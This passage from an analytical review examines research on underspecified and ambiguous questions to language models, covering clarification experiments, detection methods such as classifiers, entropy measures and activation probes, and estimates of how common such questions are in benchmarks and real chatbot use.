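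On MedDialog, adding details from a second turn raised correctness from 0% to 18%, but it also raised the share of questions where the model gave an answer that needed correcting from 8% to 61%. Naik and colleagues describe this as a shift from incomplete to ambiguous questions, and attribute it to subjective information that people can interpret in several ways. A simpler explanation is that once the model had a little information, it stopped asking for more and answered too soon. It would be odd for the questions to have become more ambiguous as they became more complete.

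The marking may also partly explain MedDialog's low final score. A doctor's reply to a patient is usually advice rather than a name or a date, and two competent doctors may give different advice. The papers don't explain how closely a reply had to match the original doctor's. The 26% could therefore understate accuracy in a way that more turns wouldn't correct.

The two papers describe the same correctness figures differently. In the first, the figures come from giving the model the later information at the start and checking its next reply. The follow-up presents them as accuracy after each turn of a conversation. These tests differ because a model that sees every fact at once has no earlier mistake of its own to build on. The figures therefore aren't safe evidence that a model copes well with facts that arrive gradually.

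Correctness rose at every step on every dataset, but this may also be partly automatic. If the researchers kept the correct answers and retried only the failures, the total could not have fallen. Retrying helps even without new information, because the temperature setting makes the replies vary. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three. Naik and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the user asked the same question again, so there is no way to separate the effect of retrying from the effect of the added facts.

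SQuAD questions come with a passage that should already contain the answer, so the user has few missing facts to supply. The model's accuracy still rose from 92% to 97% when it had a second and third chance, eliminating five of every eight failures. If there were 100 questions in total, the model initially failed only eight, which is a very small sample, but the improvement suggests that correction helps even when the original question is complete.

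### Hints from a user who knew the answer

The user in the experiment knew the reference answer and sometimes gave away most of it. Naik and colleagues print an exchange about the first representative government in the Western world, in which the user's clue was the year 509 BC. That is the traditional founding date of the Roman Republic, which was the reference answer. A person who needed to ask the original question would be unlikely to know the date. In its second reply, the model named the Roman Republic as the earliest Western government to start in that year. This counts as a success on the second turn, although the model had answered an easier question about a date and never mentioned representative government in that reply.

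The exchange about social security agreements is much more realistic because a real user would know which country they meant, and the model needed that fact to answer.

The Housing Benefit exchange falls between the two, because the user's correction supplied a fact but also revealed that "Yes" was wrong. Many ShARC questions are ultimately answered yes or no, so learning that one answer is wrong can reveal the right one. If all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's unsatisfactory answers on ShARC had been a plain yes or no, it could have reached 72% on the second turn just by reversing each one after a correction. It actually reached 60%.

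The source of the user's circumstances is also unclear. The researchers were not applying for Housing Benefit, so they had to take the details from the dataset or make them up. Someone who knows that the reference answer is "No" can easily choose details that lead to it, whereas a real applicant has only one set of circumstances and may not know which details matter.

Hints probably affect the factual datasets differently from the others. An AmbigNQ user can legitimately clarify which film or date they meant. But when a SQuAD or NQ-open question has only one reading, the user can do little except give a clue or say that the answer was wrong. On ShARC, MultiWOZ and MedDialog, users have plenty of genuine information to give. Only three exchanges were published, so readers cannot tell how much of each improvement came from genuine information rather than hints.

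### Which results carry over to newer models

The figures have not changed since March 2025. The follow-up repeats the first-turn shares and all 18 correctness scores exactly. ACIIDS, an Asian conference on information and database systems, included the original paper in its April 2026 meeting in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. Naik and colleagues' conference abstract makes the same claims as before and contains no figures.

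The scores are now dated. Newer models have far more factual knowledge than GPT-3.5 Turbo and would probably do better on NQ-open. They may also respond with clarifying questions more or less often, which would change the split between the two labels even on the same questions.

The contrast between SQuAD and ShARC is more robust. Both give the model a passage and a question, and both mostly have short answers, so they are more closely matched than any other pair of the six from different subject areas. In SQuAD the passage contains the answer, whereas in ShARC it contains a rule, and the answer depends on whether the rule applies to the asker. On the first turn, the model scored 92% on SQuAD and 11% on ShARC. Counting every clarifying question as a success would have raised the ShARC score to only 39%.

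Using the 92% to predict accuracy on questions about benefit rules would have overstated it by 81 points on the first reply, but by only 9 points with context from three turns. Hints and second chances probably made the 9-point gap smaller than it would be for real users.

A stronger model could narrow the first-reply gap by stating the conditions clearly, if the marker accepted that as an answer. Knowing more about the rules would not close the gap. If half of the people who ask whether they can get a benefit are eligible, and they all send the same message, a model that must answer yes or no will be right for half of them.

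## Detecting an underspecified question before answering it

A model can ask for a missing fact before answering only if something signals that the fact is missing. The message patterns can't provide that signal, because they appear only after the user has reacted to a first reply. A detector that runs before the reply can use only the question, any accompanying passage or earlier messages, and whatever a model can infer from them.

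### Asking a language model for a label

The simplest way to detect an underspecified question is to prompt a language model to classify it. In their follow-up paper, Naik and colleagues do this with an agent that processes each question before GPT-3.5 Turbo answers it. The agent labels the question "Normal", "Incomplete" or "Ambiguous" and explains why. If the question is incomplete or ambiguous, the agent uses the available context to rewrite it as a clear and complete one, or returns a clarifying question if it can't. One version of the agent runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.

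The table shows the share of questions each version of the agent flagged on the first turn. The accuracy columns list, in order, the results without the agent, with the GPT version, and with the Llama version.

| Dataset | Flagged (GPT, Llama) | First-turn accuracy | Third-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 76%, 34% | 0.92, 0.71, 0.75 | 0.97, 0.97, 0.85 |
| NQ-open | 91%, 19% | 0.81, 0.83, 0.80 | 0.89, 0.94, 0.93 |
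| AmbigNQ | 52%, 17% | 0.63, 0.65, 0.59 | 0.78, 0.90, 0.81 |
| ShARC | 99%, 87% | 0.11, 0.19, 0.12 | 0.83, 0.82, 0.85 |
| MultiWOZ | 85%, 53% | 0.04, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.48, 0.57, 0.69 |
| MedDialog | 99%, 95% | 0.00, 0.08, 0.15 | 0.26, 0.50, 0.66 |

Most of the GPT version's flags on SQuAD must be false alarms. It labeled 73% of the questions incomplete and 3% ambiguous, yet the model had answered 92% correctly without help, and no questions had matched the message patterns for incompleteness. The labels are also odd on NQ-open and AmbigNQ. The GPT version flagged a much larger share of NQ-open questions than of AmbigNQ questions, although AmbigNQ's questions come from NQ-open, and neither version labeled more than 7% of AmbigNQ questions ambiguous.

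Naik and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the classifier detects. One likely reason is that its instructions list the three labels without defining them. In the run they print, the agent labels a question "complete", which is not one of the three.

The false alarms on SQuAD did real damage, and the published figures show where. The GPT version left 24% of the questions alone. Even if the model could answer all of those, at least 68% of the questions were ones that the agent flagged and the model could already answer. With the agent, flagged questions with correct answers made up only 50% of the total, so at least 18 of the 21 lost points came from flagged questions. (This treats the paper's 50% as a share of all questions. As a share of flagged questions, it would be too low to fit an overall accuracy of 0.71.)

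Rewriting questions unnecessarily doesn't always reduce accuracy. On NQ-open, the GPT version flagged 91% of the questions, and accuracy rose slightly. Rewriting may do more harm on SQuAD because each question has to match a particular passage, and a rewrite can weaken that match.

On MedDialog, the Llama version of the agent raised third-turn accuracy from 0.26 to 0.66. But both versions flagged almost every question, so labeling every question "Incomplete" would have detected about as many incomplete questions. The improvement probably came mainly from the steps after flagging, although Naik and colleagues report, without giving figures, that accuracy drops when the agent skips the classification step.

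The reported gains on five of the six datasets hold only if one picks the better version for each dataset. The Llama version lowered first-turn accuracy on NQ-open and AmbigNQ, and the GPT version finished a point lower on ShARC. The agent also needed three to seven model calls per conversation.

A more detailed prompt might work better. The one in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) defines ambiguity to include missing context and asks the model to list possible interpretations. However, *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* describes past results from prompt-based detection as largely equivalent to random guessing. Naik and colleagues themselves recommend replacing the prompt with an ordinary trained classifier.

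### Training a classifier on labelled questions

A trained classifier learns from labeled questions. Its input can be the words themselves or an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Characterization and Detection of Incompleteness and Ambiguity in Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* tests both approaches. According to its abstract, effective detectors need only the question and its context, but the abstract gives no accuracy figures.

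A classifier could score well without learning to detect incomplete questions. If its training labels came from the message patterns, it would be learning how GPT-3.5 Turbo behaves, which may not carry over to a newer model. It might also learn to recognize the dataset. The patterns labelled 92% of MedDialog questions incomplete and none of those in SQuAD, so a classifier that only distinguished patients' messages from questions about Wikipedia would also score well.

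Some trained detectors are built for one setting. *Detecting Ambiguities to Guide Query Rewrite for Robust Conversations* (2025) uses real conversations with a workplace assistant to design rules and features for a classifier that selects which queries to rewrite.

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train ARCHIVE, a detector for general questions that looks for conflicting answers. They call a question ambiguous if two of its valid answers cannot both be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, but "Where is the Colosseum?" is not, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under the same reading.

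ARCHIVE first uses a small classifier to catch visibly defective questions, such as an unfinished "what is the". For the rest, it prompts a language model five times for possible answers and keeps the ten most frequent. A second model classifies whether each answer implies, contradicts or is merely compatible with each of the others. A final classifier uses the question and these comparisons to predict whether the question is ambiguous.

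ARCHIVE beat nine other methods on a new set of 4,703 questions. It improved F1 by up to 10.4% and ran 16 times faster than its best competitor. F1 here measures the balance between catching ambiguous questions and avoiding false alarms. But all 1,512 visibly defective questions came from one search log, and 948 of the 996 open-ended ones came from another single source, so some of the score may reflect differences in style between sources. The AmbigNQ questions are a fairer test because the 414 ambiguous ones and the 1,265 others came from the same source.

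ARCHIVE can also detect conflicts only among the answers the language model produces. If none of those answers includes the London premiere, the Harry Potter question will look clear. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by supplying a relevant passage, but a live system would have to find that passage itself.

### Measuring uncertainty over readings

Instead of asking whether a question has several readings, a detector can estimate how uncertain the user's meaning is. The usual measure is entropy. If reading *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, then

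*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. With *k* equally likely readings, the formula reduces to log₂ *k*.

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) measures a question's ambiguity as log₂ *k*, where *k* is the number of possible readings. One of its examples is "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", which could refer to the whole company or to either of its two segments. For 2023, the answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. If the three readings are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If 90% of users meant the whole company and 5% meant each segment, the entropy would be only 0.57 bits, but the paper's measure would still give 1.58.

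Whether to ask a clarifying question depends on how likely the alternative readings are. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly ever does. Asking which Boston every time would annoy people for little benefit.

For most questions, the true probability of each possible reading is unknown, so Zhang and Choi estimate it by having the model simulate the user. Their method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write one clarifying question and then generate ten possible user replies. Another model groups replies that mean the same thing. The method uses each group's share of the replies as the estimated probability of that reading, then calculates the entropy across the groups.

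One of their examples is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" The model asks whether the user means awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80% choose awards won and 20% choose nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. But few people would say that a singer "has" an award she was only nominated for, so requiring a clarifying question can make a clear question seem uncertain. And because the model asks only one question, it may miss other gaps. If it responds to the Housing Benefit question by asking for the user's age, the simulated replies will vary in age but may not mention savings.

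Zhang and Choi tested whether INTENT-SIM's score identifies the questions where clarification would correct a wrong answer. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question from this group scores higher than a randomly chosen question outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | INTENT-SIM | Entropy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.628 | 0.625 |
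| Llama 2 13B | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.501 | 0.532 |

These results, from AmbigQA, are weak. The simpler method in the last column, which samples several answers to the original question and measures how much they vary, did nearly as well on GPT-3 and better on the smallest model. When Zhang and Choi allowed clarification on 30% of the questions, both methods achieved 49% of the available improvement on GPT-3, compared with 30% for choosing questions at random. All three models are now old, and a better model might simulate users' replies more realistically.

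In principle, variation among answers is a poor guide to ambiguity. A model that knows little about a clear question may give a different wrong answer each time, while one that always assumes the default reading will give the same answer to an ambiguous question. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, therefore split the uncertainty about an answer into three parts:

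total = specification + residual + epistemic.

Specification uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that would disappear, on average, if the user explained what they meant. Residual uncertainty would remain after that explanation, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own limitations. Suppose half of the people who ask whether they qualify for Housing Benefit do qualify. A perfect model then starts with one bit of uncertainty, all of it specification uncertainty, because the user's circumstances determine the answer. The model would also have one bit of uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads, but that uncertainty is all residual, so no clarifying question would reduce it.

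Vashurin and colleagues estimate the specification part of uncertainty by comparing a model's answers under different possible clarifications. On 1,971 AmbigQA questions, total uncertainty separated ambiguous from unambiguous questions barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.53 across three model set-ups, while the specification part scored 0.60 to 0.67. On another test, which paired 1,000 questions with deliberately damaged versions, the specification part scored 0.77 to 0.79, but total uncertainty already scored 0.66 to 0.76. Artificial damage seems easier to detect than the ambiguity in real searches, so results on damaged questions probably overstate how well detectors would work for ordinary users.

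### Reading the model's internal activations

A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from these numbers. It needs one pass through the model and no generated text, so it takes much less computation than sampling ten replies.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six open-weight models to recognize unanswerable questions. They used two datasets for each of three causes: a maths problem lacks a quantity, a passage lacks the answer, or nobody knows the answer. Only a missing quantity makes a question incomplete in a way the user can easily repair. A clarifying question won't help when nobody knows the answer, as with "Did we invent math or discover it?"

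The probes were very accurate when tested on the kind of data they were trained on, with average AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98. They also transferred well between datasets with the same cause, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths datasets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage datasets. Transfer scores between maths and passages ranged from 0.17 to 0.94, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Probes trained on one set of questions with unknown answers scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths datasets.

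A probe can also rank questions fairly well but have its cut-off in the wrong place. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on other kinds of data and used them to decide when a model should decline to answer. For two of the models, the cut-off flagged 94% to 99% of the maths questions and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions, although half of each set was unanswerable. Across the four models tested, instructing the model to decline unanswerable questions worked better than the probe.

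One test of probes used 423 conversations in which the user reveals one part of a task per turn, giving 1,661 conversation states. A state counts as underspecified until the user has revealed a sufficient set of facts, much like the sets that define an incomplete question. In 21% of the conversations, the user provides enough facts before the last turn, so the turn number alone does not determine the label. Eight of the researchers checked the labels and found that some facts labeled necessary only confirmed what anyone would assume. The team repaired what it could and dropped 81 of the original 504 conversations.

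Probes trained on single questions failed in multi-turn conversations. In the middle and later layers, where the probes had previously worked best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe classified the task as complete too early, usually by one or two turns. A detector that scores very well on a single-turn benchmark could therefore lead a model to stop asking clarifying questions too soon.

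Training on the conversations raised AUROC to about 0.93, but most of the increase came from the turn's position, since later turns are more likely to be complete. Comparing activations only at the same turn number lowered the average AUROC to between 0.79 and 0.81. A simple classifier based on which words the user had written scored 0.79, so the activations added little information beyond the text.

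Kamiński and colleagues then used the retrained probes to determine when each model should ask a clarifying question. Between 74% and 88% of the turns the probes flagged were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% of turns flagged at random. The probes flagged 68% to 90% of all underspecified turns.

In one example, a user wants to know how much money a muffin sale will raise. The probe gives a 99.5% chance that the task is underspecified on the first turn and 79% on the second, so the model responds with a question each time. On the third turn the estimate drops to 35%, and the model answers $144. The user has not yet mentioned plans to donate a quarter of the muffins. When the user does so on the next turn, the model corrects its answer to $108.

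### What each kind of error costs

If a detector misses an underspecified question, the user gets a confident guess. If it flags a complete one, the user gets a needless question or, with an agent that rewrites questions, possibly an answer to something they didn't ask. Let *p* be the probability that a question is underspecified, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If a well-timed question costs nothing, asking is worthwhile when

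*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If failing to ask a needed clarifying question does nine times as much harm as asking an unnecessary one, as it might for medical advice, the model should ask whenever the probability *p* that the question is underspecified exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should ask only when *p* exceeds 50%.

The balance also depends on how common underspecified questions are. If 5 questions in 100 are underspecified, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of complete questions makes 4 correct flags and 19 false ones. If 80 in 100 are underspecified, the same detector makes 64 correct flags and 4 false ones. This partly explains why an agent that flags nearly every question can help on MedDialog but do harm on SQuAD.

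In the conversations that Kamiński and colleagues tested, failing to notice that a question was incomplete did surprisingly little harm. Conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as the others, within four percentage points for every model. But the simulated user supplied the remaining facts whatever the model had answered. Someone who reads "Yes" in reply to a question about Housing Benefit and closes the window gives the model no chance to correct its answer.

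False alarms and poorly chosen questions were common. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with a probe, the model asked at least one question that the simulated user lacked the information to answer.

Kamiński and colleagues also tried setting the cut-off from assumed penalties of 0.1 for an extra exchange and another 0.7 for asking when the user had already said enough. This made almost no difference for two models and slightly lowered the success rate of a third. For Gemma 4 12B, success fell from 58% to 41%, below the 51% it achieved with no detector. Their formula applies only the 0.1 penalty to a well-timed question, as if the right answer always followed, but in these conversations it often did not.

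## How many benchmark questions and user questions are underspecified

Whether a detector of underspecified questions helps or harms depends partly on how common those questions are. Published estimates range from about 10% of quiz questions to more than 75% of short questions put to chatbots. Some of this variation reflects a real difference between the questions, because quiz writers try to leave nothing out. Much of it comes from differences in who labelled the questions, what they could look up, and how much information had to be missing for a question to count as underspecified.

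### Estimates from a classifier

In February 2026, Huang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to label questions from four benchmarks as "fully specified" or "underspecified". They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions (the Google searches behind NQ-open), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and TriviaQA (quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts), and all 824 from FRAMES, which has longer multi-step questions. The share labelled underspecified ranged from 15.9% for TriviaQA to 53.4% for FRAMES.

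Huang and colleagues distinguish four types of underspecification.

| Type | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Missing component | What's the capital? | The country or region |
| Undetermined word or reference | When did the Giants last reach the playoffs? | The football or the baseball team |
| Undetermined perspective or granularity | When did the First World War break out? | The assassination that triggered it or the declarations of war |
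| Undetermined standard or preference | Which smartwatches of 2023 are best? | What makes a watch good |

A question is incomplete if a component is missing, and ambiguous if a reference or perspective is undetermined. Questions of preference are a borderline case of underspecification, since two buyers with different tastes can both be right about which watch is best. A benchmark of short factual answers should contain few such questions.

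The classifier's prompt did not include this list. It instructed the classifier to act as an expert analyst and choose between the two labels, but defined neither. The classifier also received each question without the passages that some of these datasets provide, so it may have labeled some HotpotQA questions as underspecified even though they are clear when read with their paragraphs.

### What the classifier's errors do to the estimate

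Huang and colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of questions with known labels. It was right on 71% of 855 questions from three existing collections, and on 77% of 150 questions that an author trained in linguistics had checked. With 150 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 70% to 84%. They picked this model from ten candidates because it did best on these two sets, so both figures are probably slightly too high.

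Correcting a share for such errors takes two rates. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of underspecified questions that the classifier flags. Specificity, *t*, is the share of complete questions that it leaves alone. If the true share of underspecified questions is *p*, the classifier will flag a share

*q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*),

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

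An accuracy of 0.77 does not determine the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, but a simple first assumption is that both equal 0.77. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), the master's thesis behind the paper, allows a better estimate because it reports a separate F1 for each label, using the same model and the same 855 questions. The scores are 0.72 for underspecified questions and 0.69 for complete ones. Combined with the overall accuracy of 0.71, they imply a sensitivity of about 0.76 and a specificity of about 0.65, so the classifier wrongly flagged about a third of the complete questions as underspecified.

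| Assumed rates | FRAMES (53.4% flagged) | TriviaQA (15.9% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.77, specificity 0.77 | 56% | −13% |
| Sensitivity 0.76, specificity 0.65 | 45% | −47% |

The corrected share for TriviaQA is negative, which is impossible. With a specificity of 0.65, the classifier would flag 35% of the TriviaQA questions even if all of them were complete, but it flagged fewer than half that many. It must therefore wrongly flag complete questions less often in TriviaQA than in the test set, and its error rates on FRAMES may differ from the test rates too. The correction can't recover the true shares, but it shows that the classifier's errors are large enough to account for the whole TriviaQA figure.

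The estimated share of underspecified questions also depends on the prompt. For the thesis, Huang gave the same model the names of the four types and 150 worked examples, which raised its accuracy on the 855 questions to 73%. This version flagged 9.8% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 30.0% of 1,000 from Natural Questions and 39.4% of 1,000 from HotpotQA. The drop on TriviaQA from 15.9% to 9.8% is too large to be sampling error. The same calculation as before gives the new version a sensitivity of about 0.76 and a specificity of about 0.71. Correcting for those rates would cut the share to about 2% for Natural Questions and 22% for HotpotQA, and would make it negative again for TriviaQA.

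The classifier's explanations show some of its errors. The original version flagged a request to name the continents of five cities as underspecified because one of them, Istanbul, lies in both Europe and Asia. A larger model flagged a question about Australia's population in 2021 because the question named no data source. A third model did not flag "who is the present chief of army", even though the question names no country.

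Some FRAMES questions may have been flagged as underspecified because they are difficult. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier identified the composer as Franz Liszt but flagged the question on the grounds that historians dispute what his father died of. That might make the answer uncertain, but the question has only one meaning and isn't missing any fact the user could supply. If questions that require long chains of facts are often flagged for such reasons, the 53.4% partly measures difficulty.

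The human labels are not fully consistent either. In the thesis's test data, a request for the ten best rock guitarists of all time is labeled complete, while one for the ten best-rated restaurants in New York is labeled underspecified. Huang suggests that people recognize a common ranking of guitarists but know several ways of rating restaurants. This subtle distinction is hard for a model to draw without a definition of underspecification.

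### Why people with an encyclopedia find more

In the best-known human estimate, from 2020, Min and colleagues had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to a sample of NQ-open questions. The annotators found more than one answer for over half of them. Five people had already answered each NQ-open test question, and any two of them gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time. Min and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguity, although they compared the answers as strings of text, so "UK" and "United Kingdom" would count as a disagreement.

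Min and colleagues' figure of over half is well above the 30.0% that Huang's classifier flagged in Natural Questions, probably mainly because the annotators and the classifier had different information. In a sample of 100 AmbigNQ questions that Min and colleagues sorted by type, 39% left open which event the user meant, 27% which property and 23% which person or thing. (A question could have more than one type.) Like the Harry Potter question, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" has a second answer that many people asking won't know about. A father and son with that name both played, and the father had 69.5 sacks and the son 91.5.

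Lee and colleagues call such questions "knowledge-dependent", in contrast to "surface-detectable" ones such as "Who won?" A classifier that uses only a question's wording should catch most surface-detectable questions but will miss many knowledge-dependent ones.

The two methods differ in more than strictness. When Huang tested a range of models on 300 AmbigNQ questions, their accuracy was between 43% and 61%, close to guessing. The questions the models flagged were largely different from those with several listed answers, whereas models that were only stricter than the annotators would have flagged mostly questions from that group. Huang suspects that the annotators were inconsistent and that searching Wikipedia inflated the number of readings. Huang and colleagues therefore left AmbigNQ out of their main test set and used only a few uncontroversial examples from it in the smaller one.

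Which share is more useful depends on its purpose. Counting every defensible answer, as Min and colleagues did, helps identify reference answers that might be unfair. Most of those readings are irrelevant when deciding whether a model should ask a clarifying question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for clarifying questions, drops "What is Neymar known for?" because nearly everyone means the footballer. It also drops a question about the population of Rejowiec, a small place in Poland, because only someone who had seen the hidden source documents would notice the ambiguity. By that standard, the share of ambiguous questions in NQ-open would be far below one half.

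### How question writing raises or lowers the share

Generating questions automatically can produce many underspecified ones. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) audits two benchmarks that pair questions with pictures, and finds that 59% of the questions in E-VQA and 47% in InfoSeek are ambiguous. "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or width. "In which country or region does this animal live?" could be answered with "North America" or "United States". The paper attributes most of these faults to templates and programs that drop qualifiers when turning database entries into questions. The most common omission in both benchmarks is a detail about place, which is missing from 27.5% of questions in E-VQA and 30.3% in InfoSeek.

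Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to exclude underspecified questions. Besides requiring "which city" instead of "where", they required answers that would never change. A writer could ask who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*, but not without naming the season. Writers could not add "as of 2023" to a question. ChatGPT checked drafts for missing units, changing answers and multiple answers, and sent faulty ones back. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed or if the second person doubted that it had only one answer.

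Some questions were still ambiguous. When a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, 2.8% turned out to have real faults. Ambiguity was among the most common faults. For example, one question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

In 2025, Haas and colleagues found more when they cut the set down to make SimpleQA Verified. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, they compared the sources for each of the remaining 1,218 questions. They removed 101 questions with non-numerical answers (8.3% of the 1,218) because they were clearly ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers. They also removed 44 numerical questions whose sources differed too much, and gave the other numerical questions a range of acceptable answers. For example, the benchmark accepts any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 for Lilongwe's longitude.

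The 8.3% is not an estimate of ambiguity in the original SimpleQA. It includes clear questions on which sources conflict, and it comes after several rounds in which Haas and colleagues preferred questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. All three models are more likely to miss a question if it is faulty, so those rounds probably raised the share of faulty questions.

SimpleQA Verified has few underspecified questions by design. A typical question asks on what day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born, and few people would phrase a question so carefully. The benchmark's share of underspecified questions therefore can't be used to estimate the share in ordinary use.

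### Questions that people put to chatbots

Studies of users' questions also use language models to label them. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to classify 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. GPT-4 labelled each query sufficient, slightly underspecified, or critically underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without some important missing fact. It labelled more than 23% critically underspecified (the paper's conclusion gives over 25%), including "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why."

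They checked the classifier on artificial requests for recommendations of films, gifts and plants, where they controlled how many of the user's requirements each request revealed. A request that revealed at most one requirement counted as critical. GPT-4 found only 14% of the critical requests overall, and 1% of those about films. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the non-critical requests.

Putting these rates into the correction formula gives a share of about 177%, which is as impossible as the negative shares for TriviaQA. The rates therefore don't show that GPT-4 misses most underspecified queries or that the true share is far above 23%. The artificial test probably uses a different standard from GPT-4's. A request for a film that mentions only the genre leaves out a lot, but a decent suggestion is still possible, so GPT-4 could reasonably not label the request as underspecified. Herlihy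 and colleagues acknowledge that people still need to check the labels. They also expect a higher share of underspecified queries among beginners, since many OpenAssistant users were experienced at writing prompts.

Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-4o to label 3,580 queries from five collections used to test chatbots. About 70% came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to two models and choose the better reply. A query could have several labels. GPT-4o called 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous, so at most about 20% were underspecified in the narrow sense of having either label. It also called 19% subjective and 76% open-ended, so the share is much higher if the definition includes those labels. Three models separately judged whether each query needed more context, and all three agreed that 1,881 (53%) did.

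The 2% for ambiguity is probably too low because GPT-4o read each query without looking anything up, which is also why classifiers struggle with AmbigNQ. The labels also appear noisy. The shares for "open-ended" and "closed-ended" add up to 103.6%, so at least 3.6% of the queries must have received both labels, although the two are meant to be opposites. Malaviya and colleagues had people check a sample of the follow-up questions that models proposed, and they judged about 76% of these important. That supports using the follow-up questions, but it doesn't test whether the shares are accurate.

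The highest and most recent estimate comes from *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, September 2026), which used 500 questions from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o labelled more than 75% of the questions underspecified, meaning that they lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. It also labelled 377 of the 500 as having more than one valid answer.

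Several choices push this figure up. Kirsten and colleagues kept only messages of 15 to 100 characters that ended with a question mark, which excludes anyone who explained their situation at length. Their examples of underspecified questions include "Why do people lie?", which could call for psychology or philosophy, but a model can answer it sensibly without asking for clarification. Two of the researchers checked the automatic labels in other parts of the study, but they report no such check for these 500 questions. The questions were also all written to GPT-4 models, so they may not reflect how people write to current ones.

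| Queries | What the label means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,580 from five collections (Malaviya and colleagues) | Ambiguous | 2% |
| Same queries | Incomplete | 18% |
| 600 from OpenAssistant (Herlihy and colleagues) | Lacks an important fact | Over 23% |
| 3,580 from five collections | Needs more context, according to all three models | 53% |
| 500 short questions from WildChat (Kirsten and colleagues) | Lacks detail for a concrete answer | Over 75% |
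| 3,580 from five collections | Open-ended | 76% |

The labels "incomplete" and "lacks an important fact" come closest to describing a question that a model can't properly answer as it stands, and each applies to roughly a fifth to a quarter of questions. That range is probably the best available guess for general chatbot use, but it rests on unchecked labels from older models, and the share must vary a great deal by subject. In the six-dataset experiment, the model asked for more information on 92% of the patients' questions.

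### From the share to the score

Let *u* be the share of underspecified questions in a set, *a* the accuracy on complete questions and *b* the accuracy on underspecified ones. The overall accuracy is

*A* = (1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*.

A hypothetical model answers 90% of complete questions correctly and 30% of underspecified ones. If 10% of a benchmark's questions are underspecified, the model scores 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.84. If 50% of users' questions are underspecified, its accuracy for users is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60, so the benchmark overstates that accuracy by 24 percentage points. If the shares were reversed, the benchmark would understate it by the same amount.

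The disagreement over how common underspecified questions are therefore matters, because with the same invented accuracies, the model would score 0.78 if 20% of users' questions were underspecified and 0.45 if 75% were.

When Haas and colleagues removed the 101 ambiguous or disputed questions from SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 56.1, so ambiguity had been making the model look slightly worse than it was. If the score were a plain average, the formula would give the model about 31 on the removed questions. This figure is approximate because the score is SimpleQA's combined measure and Haas and colleagues corrected some reference answers at the same stage. The published score then fell to 55.6, partly because they also dropped 73 questions that all the leading models could answer.

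A similar calculation is possible for Natural Questions using figures from Huang's thesis. GPT-4o's short answers exactly matched a reference answer for 29.9% of the questions labelled complete and 16.0% of those labelled underspecified. Its overall score was 25.7%, with 30% of the questions labelled underspecified. The score would have been 28.5% if 10% had been underspecified, and 19.5% if 75% had been. A classifier assigned the labels, and the true gap may be wider, since a classifier that often mislabels questions mixes the two groups. The gap may also be narrower, if the classifier tends to flag questions that are simply hard. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues rewrote the flagged questions to remove the ambiguity, and most of the scores rose.

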